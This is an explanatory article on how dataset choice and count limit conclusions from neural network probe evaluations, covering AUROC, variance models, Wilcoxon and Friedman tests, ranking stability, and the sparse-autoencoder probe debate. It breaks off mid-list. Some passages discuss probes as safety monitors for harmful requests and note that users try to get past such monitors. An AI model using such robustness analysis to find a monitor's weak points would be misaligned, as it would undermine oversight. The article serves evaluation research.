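# Dataset coverage and representativeness in evaluations of neural network probes

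## What a probing experiment measures and what its datasets stand for

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has such a list at every layer. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on these activations, without changing the network, to find out whether they carry information about some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. The labelled examples for this training come from datasets, and someone gathered or generated each dataset by one procedure from one source. A probe's score measures its performance on those particular datasets, but people usually draw broader conclusions from it.

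The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks without letting it influence the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with fifty layers, probe error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% near the output, almost never rising from one probe to the next. They also noted that a probe can predict any factor for which someone can label examples, not just the labels the network was built to predict. Their results came from two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The practice is slightly older than the name. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, traces it to 2015 papers that predicted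 grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words.

### One experiment, step by step

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) applies the same procedure to 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. One of the simplest consists of athletes' names, each labelled by whether the athlete plays basketball (yes for Jimmy Butler, no for Steve Balboni).

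1. Choose a network, a layer and a token position. The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They take the activations at the last token, because only there has the network processed the whole text.
2. Run every text through the network and store the activations at that point. Each name is now a vector, *x*, with a label, *y*, of 1 or 0.
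3. Fit a logistic regression to the training examples, up to 1,024 of them.
4. Apply the fitted probe to held-out texts from the same dataset and compare its scores with the labels. Every dataset had at least 100 test examples, and the average was 1,945.

The probe of step 3 has a short formula:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* holds one weight for each activation and *b* is a constant. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is 1. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it each text's activations lie. Training picks the *w* and *b* that minimise the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], the cross-entropy, which grows fastest when the probe gives the wrong label a probability near 1. As Alain and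 Bengio observe, this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. With more activations than examples, the probe could still fit noise, so Kantamneni and colleagues penalised large weights and, on all but the smallest training sets, used a fifth of the training data to choose the penalty's strength.

They report the result as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). The curve plots the share of positives that a classifier catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, at every cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, that this area is the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher suspicion rating than a random healthy one.

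Suppose the probe gives two basketball players scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two other athletes 0.6 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than both non-players' scores, while the 0.4 is higher than 0.2 but lower than 0.6. Three of the four pairs of a player and a non-player are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

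AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the same cut-off can give different results on two datasets with the same AUROC. Suppose that on a second dataset the players score 0.95 and 0.7 and the non-players 0.8 and 0.6. The AUROC is again 0.75, but a cut-off of 0.5, which flagged one player and one non-player in the first dataset, now flags all four.

Some probes use a transformed version of the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that maps one layer's activations to a much larger set of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Nearly all the latents are zero for any given text. The SAE's width is the number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active at once. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one recognisable concept; one in these experiments was active on the English phrase "living room". To build an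 SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 out of 16,000 to a million, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

### The dataset as part of the measurement

Belinkov writes the result of a probing experiment as PERF(*g*, *f*, D_O, D_P), where *g* is the probe, *f* the network, D_O the data on which its developers trained the network, and D_P the dataset on which researchers train and test the probe. The result, such as an AUROC, may change when only D_P changes, so it does not describe the network alone. Researchers want to know about a task, such as recognising true statements, but they have only a finite set of examples, which Belinkov, following earlier work of his with Ravichander and Hovy, regards as an imperfect proxy for the task. At the time, he found that few people had studied how the size and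 composition of the probing dataset affect results, though some papers did report results on several datasets for one property.

A study's collection is all the datasets on which it evaluates its probes. The collection of Kantamneni and colleagues has 113 datasets and is unusually varied, with subjects including New York boroughs, grammatical acceptability, spam, types of cancer, programming languages and newspaper front pages. A large collection may cover many properties with one dataset each, or one property with many datasets that present it in different forms, so the number of datasets alone does not show which kind of collection a study has.

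Experimenters also choose where the test examples come from. An in-distribution, or same-source, test uses held-out examples from the dataset that supplied the training examples, as in step 4 above. An out-of-distribution test uses examples whose source, format, language, topic or task differs from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues used eight such test sets, some of which they made by changing the language of the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Same-source tests are easy to create, since any dataset can be split, and they can detect a probe that has merely memorised its training examples. However, they do little to detect a probe that relies on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in one dataset without being the property of interest.

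### Three conclusions and their target populations

How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The target population of a conclusion is the set of datasets, inputs or situations to which it is meant to apply. Probing papers draw at least three kinds of conclusion, and their target populations have little in common.

When the claim is that a network encodes a property, the target population is the ways of expressing that property. For example, a claim that a network represents truth covers statements about geography and arithmetic, negated statements, statements in other languages, and statements within long documents. A high score on one dataset supports only the narrower claim that something in the activations separates these texts by these labels. Even that claim needs a comparison, because some datasets are easy. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained digit-recognition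 network, and the error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, purely through random transformations. Supporting the general claim takes datasets that express the property differently. A failure on one of those is informative too, although the wrong layer, the wrong token or too few examples could also explain it. Even a probe that succeeded on every dataset would not show that the network uses the property. Belinkov stresses that researchers have removed decodable properties from a network's activations without much harm to its performance.

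For the claim that probing method A beats method B, the target population is probing tasks, meaning the range of problems on which someone might have to choose between the methods. Ten thousand test examples from one dataset can give a precise estimate of the gap between A and B on that dataset. They still provide only a single observation about probing tasks, because the gap may well have the opposite sign on the next dataset.

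The ranking of methods can stay the same under a change of data that lowers their scores substantially. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of inference from test scores, collects the evidence for image classifiers. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking did not change. Other image datasets also gave large drops and stable rankings. This is only mildly encouraging for comparisons of probes, because the evidence concerns image classifiers, many of them separated by years of progress. Two probing methods that differ by 0.01 AUROC are harder to rank reliably.

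Safety monitoring is now a common use of probes in production, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). When an experiment is meant to show that a probe will work as a monitor, the target population is everything users send to the deployed system, including messages from people trying to get past the monitor. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose every test set to differ from the training data, and found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A single dataset of short harmful requests could not have exposed this failure, however large it was.

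A monitor also needs a cut-off score above which the system acts, so ranking prompts well is not enough. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a cut-off set on one dataset of harmful requests did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A company with millions of honest users probably couldn't use a probe with that error rate to block requests automatically, whatever its AUROC.

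A company would learn more about its monitor from one large, correctly labelled random sample of its traffic than from a hundred public datasets, at least until the traffic changed. But that sample would count as only one observation towards a general claim that method A beats method B.

### From scores to conclusions

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a conclusion only when combined with certain assumptions, and that broader conclusions need more of them. They distinguish five inferences and give conditions for each. These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may be enough in a particular case. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to probes.

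| Inference | Conditions in Freiesleben and Zezulka | The same step with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Test data independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and large enough | From held-out names to further names from the same source |
| Extrapolation | Performance robust across related problems and distributions; scores informative across metrics | From one dataset to other datasets |
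| Conceptualisation | The learning problem describes the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects performance | From several datasets on truth to truth itself |
| Predictability | Models diverse enough, dataset large enough, relevant features measured | From the failure of every probe to the absence of the property |
| Decision | The decision rule reflects utility, is fair across subgroups and has no bad systemic effects | From a good score to blocking requests above a cut-off |

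A test on data from the same source addresses the first row of the table. Its conditions are standard in statistics, and a careful researcher can mostly meet them by splitting the data properly. A larger test set does not establish any of the other rows. Extrapolation requires results on other datasets, and conceptualisation requires an argument that the examples cover what people mean by the label. Anyone who deploys a monitor must also consider the consequences of its errors.

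Experimental researchers call the general problem external validity, meaning the extent to which a result holds beyond the people, settings, treatments and measures of the study that produced it. *External validity*, a slide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, credits Campbell and Stanley (1963) with the classic question of which populations and variables an effect generalises to. In a probing study, the texts correspond roughly to the people; the texts' language, length and format to the settings; the probing methods to the treatments; and the AUROC or error rate to the measures.

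The dataset used to test a probe limits what its results can be generalised to. A high score on held-out names from the list of athletes' names supports a prediction about other names on that list. Results on the list don't show whether the probe would recognise a basketball player whose name appears in Chinese characters or halfway through a news story, or whether the method that performed best on basketball would also perform best on spam.

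## How the number of datasets limits a comparison between probes

To compare two probing methods, researchers usually run both on the same datasets and look at the differences. Method A might beat method B by 0.04 AUROC on the list of athletes, lose by 0.01 on spam and win by 0.03 on grammatical acceptability, for an average lead of 0.02. Other datasets would have given a different average, and how much the average would vary depends mainly on the number of datasets. The number of examples in each dataset matters less, and beyond a certain point hardly at all.

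### Two sources of variation

Let d_k be A's AUROC minus B's on dataset k. A simple model splits this difference into three parts:

d_k = δ + u_k + e_k

Here δ is the average difference over the whole target population of datasets, which is what the researcher wants to know. The term u_k is how much the true difference on dataset k departs from δ, because some datasets suit A and others suit B. The standard deviation of u_k across datasets is τ. The term e_k is noise from testing on a finite random sample of examples, and its standard deviation is σ (here a number, not the function in the probe's formula). Both u_k and e_k average zero, and they are assumed to be independent of each other and across datasets.

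With K datasets, the natural estimate of δ is the average of the K differences. That average equals δ plus the average of the u_k and the average of the e_k. Averaging K independent quantities divides their variance by K, and the variances of independent quantities add. The standard error of the estimate is therefore

SE = √((τ² + σ²) / K)

Using four times as many test examples roughly halves σ but doesn't change τ, which describes real differences between datasets. However large the test sets become, a variance of τ²/K remains, and only adding more datasets reduces it.

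This example uses invented values of τ = 0.03 and σ = 0.02 AUROC. A 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus the standard error times a factor from Student's t distribution. The factor is large for small K because the researcher must estimate the spread of the differences from the same few datasets.

| Datasets (K) | Factor | 95% interval | 95% interval with unlimited test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
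| 2 | 12.71 | ±0.32 | ±0.27 |
| 4 | 3.18 | ±0.057 | ±0.048 |
| 8 | 2.36 | ±0.030 | ±0.025 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±0.017 | ±0.014 |
| 113 | 1.98 | ±0.007 | ±0.006 |

With four datasets, unlimited test examples would narrow the interval only from ±0.057 to ±0.048, while adding four more datasets of the same size would narrow it to ±0.030. Two probing methods often differ by about 0.01 AUROC, and with these values, narrowing the interval to ±0.01 takes 53 datasets. The three invented results at the start of this section give an interval from −0.05 to +0.09, so they do not show which method is better on average.

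Even with a precise estimate of δ, the result on the next dataset remains quite uncertain. If A leads by 0.01 on average, τ is 0.03, and the u_k are normally distributed, then A is truly worse than B on 37% of datasets.

Small test sets can still be the larger problem. *PubTables-v2* (2025), which introduces a dataset for extracting tables from documents, measures the effect of σ alone, within one test set of 7,680 single pages. Its developers drew 1,000 random subsets of each size tested and checked whether these ranked the models in the same order as the full set. With 63 pages, neighbouring models in the ranking kept their order 67% of the time. Reaching 90% took 4,000 pages, and at that size only a third of the subsets reproduced the complete ranking.

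Researchers can find out which source of variance dominates in their own study. The variance of the observed differences estimates τ² + σ², and resampling the test examples within each dataset estimates σ². Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of τ², which is rough if there are few datasets. If this estimate is close to zero, larger test sets will help. Training also adds some noise, because a different random training sample gives a slightly different probe. Researchers can average this out by training several times on each dataset.

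### Treating the sampled datasets as fixed

Some researchers leave out τ, calculate a standard error from the test examples alone, and report a significant gap. This result is valid for the datasets in the study, but it does not reliably extend to probing tasks in general.

Psychologists know the same error from experiments with words. Suppose a group of people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, and the experimenter tests the difference against the variation between people. With enough participants, almost any two lists of words will differ significantly, because no two lists are exactly equally easy. The experimenter wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but the test treats those 40 words as the only ones of interest. Herbert Clark called this error the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973.

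Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that tests which ignore either the variation between people or the variation between words can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Clark's criticism changed how psychologists analyse their data, but a quarter of a century later Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, were still correcting common misconceptions about it. Many linguists now use mixed models, which estimate both kinds of variation together.

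In a comparison of probes, the test examples correspond to the people and the datasets to the words. Suppose that, in the variance model, A and B are equally good on average (δ = 0), τ and σ have the values above, and the researcher uses only σ. The standard deviation of the average difference is then 1.8 times what the researcher believes, and a test at the 5% level gives a significant result 28% of the time. Larger test sets make this worse. With sixteen times as many examples, σ falls to 0.005 and the false-positive rate rises to 75%. Adding datasets leaves the rate unchanged, because K divides both the true variance and the one that the researcher uses.

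### What a handful of datasets cannot establish

The sign test is the simplest test that treats datasets as the sample. It uses only the number of datasets on which A beat B. If the methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, each would have a 1/32 chance of winning on all five, so the two-sided p-value for five wins out of five is 2/32, or 0.0625. No result on five datasets can therefore reach the usual 5% level with this test. Six wins out of six can (p = 0.031), but at least nine datasets are needed if A loses on one, and at least twelve if it loses on two. With 113 datasets, 68 wins are enough.

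A study may also want to claim that something holds without exception, such as that A always beats B, or that a probe for truth always does better than chance. Let q be the share of datasets in the target population that are exceptions. The probability that K independent datasets contain none of them is (1 − q)^K. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

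If a researcher finds no exceptions in three datasets, the upper bound on the share of exceptions in the population is 63%, so most datasets could still be exceptions. The bound falls to 31% with eight datasets and to 2.6% with 113. The calculation assumes that the researcher would recognise an exception, but one can go unnoticed when the test set is small.

| Aim | Independent datasets needed |
|---|---|
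| Exception rate below 50%, with no exception seen | 5 |
| Two-sided sign test below 5%, with no losses | 6 |
| The same, with one loss | 9 |
| Exception rate below 10%, with no exception seen | 29 |
| 95% interval of ±0.01 AUROC (illustrative τ and σ) | 53 |
| Exception rate below 5%, with no exception seen | 59 |
| 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.01 AUROC (illustrative τ and σ) | about 104 |

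These numbers apply to supporting a general claim, but a single well-made dataset on which A clearly loses is enough to show that A does not always win.

### Related datasets count for less

The calculations so far assume that the datasets are independent, but many collections contain families of related datasets. A researcher may use one template to generate true and false statements about cities, rivers and mountains, or translate one dataset into ten languages. If probe A does unusually well on one member of a family, it will probably do well on the others, so each further member adds less information than an independent dataset would.

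Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. For families of m datasets each, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the differences d_k of two datasets in the same family. Dividing the number of datasets by the design effect gives the number of independent datasets that would be equally informative. Take 120 datasets in 12 families of 10, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 120 datasets count as about 22. With the illustrative values of τ and σ, treating them as independent gives an interval of ±0.007, while the correct interval is about ±0.017.

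Enlarging the existing families hardly helps. Adding ten more datasets to each would double the collection to 240 but raise its effective size only from 22 to 23, and further additions to these families could never raise it above 24 (the number of families divided by ρ). Adding twelve new families of ten datasets each instead would raise it to 44. When the correlation is unknown, a safe and simple procedure is to average the differences within each family and treat the 12 family averages as the sample.

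It is not always obvious which datasets belong together. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that two of the 19 image tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark use the same pictures and differ only in what the model has to predict. Datasets that share no data can also belong together if methods perform similarly on them. *SELECTOR* (2022), a study of benchmarks for optimisation algorithms, reports that algorithm performance is highly correlated across problem classes in common benchmarks. A researcher who has results for many probing methods can check for datasets on which the methods rank in nearly the same order.

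### Significance tests across datasets

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) is the standard reference on tests for comparing classifiers across multiple datasets. Demšar read the papers that compared classifiers at five machine-learning conferences and found that between a quarter and a half of them used some statistical procedure for an overall comparison. The sample size in his analysis is the number of datasets, which he notes is usually well below 30.

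The paired t-test was the most common choice for comparing two methods, and the intervals above are also based on it. Demšar raises three objections to it. First, a difference of 0.02 may not mean the same thing on an easy dataset as on a hard one. Second, with fewer than about 30 datasets, the test requires the differences to be normally distributed, and there are too few datasets to check whether they are. Third, one extreme dataset can distort the result. The first objection clearly applies to probes. Among the results that Kantamneni and colleagues list, the nine scores for one dataset all lie between 0.991 and 1, so no probe can beat another by much on it, while the scores for another dataset range from 0.551 to 0.856.

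He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test instead. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the two methods on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1, and tied differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which A won, and separately the ranks of those on which B won. Datasets with no difference count half towards each sum.
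4. Compare the smaller sum with a table of critical values.

Demšar's example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. In one version he set the minimum number of examples in a leaf (an end point of the tree) to zero, and in the other he tuned this number for the best AUC. Tuning improved the AUC on ten datasets, reduced it on two and made no difference on the other two. The ranks in favour of tuning added up to 93 and those against it to 12. With 14 datasets, a difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller of the two sums is 21 or less, so the improvement from tuning was significant.

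The sign test on the same data gives a borderline result. Splitting the two ties gives 11 wins out of 14, which is significant according to Demšar's table of critical values, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. Some of the table's entries are too lenient for a two-sided test at 5%. For example, it counts five wins out of five as significant, although the p-value is 0.0625. The Wilcoxon test uses more of the information and so detects more, but with five datasets its minimum p-value is also 0.0625, because that is the probability that all five differences have the same sign by chance.

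For three or more methods, running a separate test on every pair produces false positives by sheer number. The Friedman test starts with one overall comparison. It ranks the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks over the datasets. If M methods were equally good, every average rank R_j would be close to (M + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far they depart from that:

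χ² = 12K / (M(M + 1)) × [ΣR_j² − M(M + 1)²/4]

With four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets, the average ranks were 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96. The statistic is 9.28, which is significant after a standard correction. It shows that the versions differ, without showing which. For that, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test, in which two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

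CD = q × √(M(M + 1) / (6K))

The value of q depends on the number of methods and is 2.57 for four at the 5% level. The critical difference is then 1.25 ranks, but the best and worst versions were only 1.18 ranks apart. Fourteen datasets were therefore enough to show that some versions differed but too few to identify which ones. Detecting a difference of half a rank between two of four methods would take 88 datasets. A researcher who only wants to compare each new method with one baseline can use a less demanding threshold. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) extends the procedures to comparisons between all pairs.

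### Counting the datasets on which a method really wins

Researchers may instead want to report how many datasets A is better than B on. They usually run a significance test on each dataset and count the results with p below 0.05. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) show in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that this count can be badly wrong. If A and B were equally good on 100 independent datasets, about five results would be significant by chance, and the probability of at least one false claim would be 99.4%.

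Their alternative is to find the largest u for which the data support the statement "A is better on at least u of the N datasets". In one example, they compare two programs that analyse sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of English text. Mate scored higher on all seven, and the p-values were 0.005, 0.038, 0.082, 0.091, 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166. Counting the p-values below 0.05 gives two significant wins. But if Mate had no real advantage on any of the three datasets with the largest p-values, three values this low would be unlikely. Fisher's method gives them a combined p-value of 0.045. Any other three datasets give even stronger evidence. So every group of three contains at least one real win, which means that at most two of the seven are not real wins, and Mate is better on at least five.

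Fisher's method requires independent datasets. When datasets overlap, Dror and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, based on the Bonferroni correction, that multiplies the u-th smallest of N p-values by N − u + 1. They applied it to 12 tests of classifiers for product reviews, in which each test set appeared three times. The simple count gave ten wins for the newer classification method, and the stricter rule gave six. In a simulation with partly correlated datasets and no real differences, Fisher's method gave too many wins 23% of the time and the stricter rule 5% of the time.

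Demšar also advises against counting only significant wins, because this can hide a consistent advantage. If A beat B on all of a thousand datasets, but never by a significant margin, the count would be zero despite overwhelming evidence for A. The example of Mate and Redshift shows the same problem on a small scale.

### Datasets are not random draws

One objection to all these calculations is that τ²/K describes the error of a random sample from a population of probing tasks, but researchers work with convenience samples. They use datasets that are available, that earlier papers used or that they can generate easily.

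The objection is correct, and Demšar's experiments illustrate how serious the problem can be. He repeatedly compared learning algorithms on ten datasets drawn from a pool of forty, imitating a researcher who prefers datasets that suit a particular algorithm. In some of these experiments, a dataset on which the favoured algorithm led by five percentage points was only about twice as likely to be chosen as one on which it trailed by five. As he strengthened the preference, the measured differences between the algorithms grew. Readers cannot detect such a preference from the p-value, because it is calculated from the selected datasets alone.

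Without random sampling, the tests are still meaningful but support a narrower conclusion. If the conclusion covers only the datasets in the study, a significant result shows that the differences on them are not all noise, and the method of Dror and colleagues shows on how many of them A is really better. A researcher can also treat the datasets as typical of the field's practices for making datasets, and draw conclusions about other datasets made the same way. This is close to what readers want to know from many comparisons of methods. It is much less useful for evaluating a monitor, because the people trying to get past the monitor do not follow those practices.

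The interval is also a rough minimum for the uncertainty. Biased selection normally adds error to that of random sampling, so if a random sample of four datasets would leave the sign of δ in doubt, four convenient ones can hardly settle it. Defending a conclusion from four datasets requires a reason to think that τ is small, for example that A contains everything B does and can only fail by overfitting. Such an argument may be good, but it relies on knowledge of the methods rather than on the four results.

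### Mean, wins, ranks and worst case

The same results can rank a different probing method first depending on how the researcher summarises them. The following AUROCs for four probing methods on five datasets are invented.

| Dataset | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.90 | **0.92** | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | **0.88** | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 4 | **0.98** | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
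| 5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.75 | **0.80** |
| Mean | **0.872** | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Wins | 1 | **3** | 0 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 2.6 | 2.2 | **2.0** | 3.2 |
| Worst case | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.75 | **0.80** |

A has the highest mean, B has the most wins, C has the best mean rank, and D has the best worst case. Each summary measures something different and has its own weakness.

The mean estimates δ, and it is the right choice if 0.01 AUROC is worth the same on every dataset. But a single dataset can dominate it. A ranks first only because of dataset 4, without which C would have the highest mean, 0.855 against 0.845. Dehghani and colleagues describe a real case from research on agents that play Atari games. Agents score orders of magnitude higher than people on a few games, such as Atlantis, and these games dominate the mean over all 46. Many researchers have therefore switched to the median, which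 ranks the agents differently.

The number of wins estimates how likely a method is to come first on another dataset. It ignores margins, so B's three leads of 0.01 count for more than its two large failures. Mean rank takes all positions into account, but it depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In the table, C has a better mean rank than B. If the researcher drops A and D, B has the better mean rank, 1.4 against 1.6, although the scores of B and C haven't changed.

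A probe's worst score across datasets is the natural summary for a monitor that someone will attack, because an attacker looks for the weakest point. This score comes from a single dataset and tends to fall as more datasets are added, so worst scores from collections of different sizes are not comparable. It is also the summary most sensitive to test-set noise and to wrong labels in one dataset.

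It is best to choose the summary before seeing the results, based on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. Publishing every method's score on every dataset lets readers with other purposes calculate their own summaries.

### How stable rankings are in practice

Dehghani and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that the choice of datasets can decide a ranking. They used the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, to rank the models on every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

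They found the same on other benchmarks. In the image suite with 19 tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking, and the correlation was negative on some tasks. (Kendall's correlation is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order.) On Long Range Arena, a test of models for long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they list separately. Leaving out one task changed the winner in two of the four cases they show.

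Some of this instability comes from comparing dozens of strong models at once. When many models perform almost equally well, the top one will often change, while two methods that are far apart in performance will keep their order. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns among seven algorithms for detecting unusual data points. The study varied the datasets (chosen from 690), the algorithms' settings, the metric and the random seeds, producing 1,016 versions of the comparison. Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of the versions. Of the two weaker algorithms, one came first once and the other never did.

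The choice of datasets and the algorithms' settings made the most difference, and the random seeds made very little. With 100 datasets, an algorithm's average rank had a standard deviation of about 0.34 from one version to another, while all seven average ranks lay within 1.51 of each other. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.2. Beyond 200, other sources of variation dominate. Their figures may understate the variation for large collections, because random subsets of the same 690 datasets overlap. Two subsets of 400 share 232 datasets on average, so their results differ less than those from two independent collections would.

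*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables that contain both text and numbers, avoids the overlap by splitting its tables into separate groups. Its developers treat the tables as draws from an unknown population, much as the variance model does, and estimate how close their ranking of 445 prediction methods is to the ranking on the whole population. They measured how well the rankings from separate groups of up to 54 tables agreed, then extrapolated to 108. They also corrected for the fact that two independent groups disagree more with each other than either does with the population, because both contribute error. They conclude that 108 tables give a ranking close to the population's.

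A small selection of datasets can give a misleading ranking even when such selections do well on average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests how well small selections of tasks preserve the ranking of agents. Random selections did fairly well on average, but on SciCode, one of the benchmarks, the worst case had a rank correlation of −0.19, slightly worse than no relation. A study with a few datasets makes only one such selection, and its results can't show whether it was a bad one. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) examines how to choose a small set of datasets that preserves the ranking on a larger pool. This can save a great deal of computing, provided that the larger pool represents the target population.

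More varied datasets can make a ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examined 18 benchmarks and found that the more the best model varied from task to task, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. The variance model predicts this, since greater variety means a larger τ. A researcher could get a stable ranking by using only similar datasets, but it would apply to a narrower population. An equally stable ranking for the wider population requires more datasets.

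None of these studies is about probes, so a figure such as 200 datasets does not apply directly to them. The number of datasets needed depends on how large τ is relative to the gap between the methods. With these illustrative values, five datasets give an interval of ±0.045, which could be enough to separate a good method from a poor one. Comparing two nearly equal methods with an interval of ±0.005 takes about 200 datasets.

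## The dispute over sparse autoencoder probes: one dataset, a few, or 113

Between October 2024 and April 2025, several research groups compared probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's latents with probes trained on raw activations. They disagreed about which worked better, and their evaluations ranged from a single task to 113 datasets.

There were reasonable arguments both for and against expecting SAE probes to outperform probes on raw activations. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so it cannot add information, and it loses some because its reconstruction is imperfect. But if each latent corresponds to a concept, a probe may need only a few of them and should overfit less, especially when labelled examples are scarce.

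### A slight advantage on one task

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published early experiments under the title *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* ("features" is their word for latents). Their probes separated harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic sets and on one set named "human". The SAEs' training data included extra biology text. The best SAE probes used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, instead of reading only the last token.

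On the synthetic sets, the max-pooled latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better. On the human set, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet, the larger of the two models. The latents had their clearest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

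Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat these findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and called raw activations a strong baseline. In a side result, a probe trained only on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, did about as well as the other two probes, which also counts against a special role for the latents.

The several test sets all concerned one task, and most came from similar synthetic sources, so they count as one family in the variance model. The difference changed sign even within this family, so the experiments gave little basis for predicting its sign on an unrelated task.

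### 113 datasets and a selection rule

Kantamneni and colleagues published their much broader comparison in February 2025. They did not simply ask which type of probe had the higher average. Someone who builds probes can try several methods and keep the best, so a method that is worse on average can still be worth having if it wins on some datasets and the builder can tell which. They therefore measured what SAE probes add to an existing set of methods, and called this the "quiver of arrows" approach:

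1. Train five kinds of baseline probe on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. Try ten settings for each.
2. Choose the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are examples set aside from the training set, and record its AUROC on the test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and choose again by validation AUROC.
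4. Subtract the test AUROC of step 2 from that of the new choice.

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. A builder choosing by validation score would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.01 on the test set. Choosing by test score would hide such mistakes, and with many SAE probes, one would often score highest by luck.

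With ample, balanced training data, the rule chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. On the other 99 datasets, the rule chose the same probe whether or not SAE probes were available, so the difference was zero. The change in the average therefore comes entirely from 14 datasets, and a loss of 0.02 on each would lower the average by only 0.0025. The SAE probes were also not necessarily better on those 14, because with at most about 200 validation examples, the rule could easily rank two similar probes in the wrong order.

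Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once gives this kind of error more chances to occur. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe still did worse. They had also picked the SAEs' L0 and the number of latents partly by test results averaged over all the datasets, which if anything favoured the SAE probes.

The hoped-for advantage of SAE probes lay in harder conditions, so the researchers created three:

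- **Data scarcity.** They used 20 training-set sizes, from 2 examples to 1,024.
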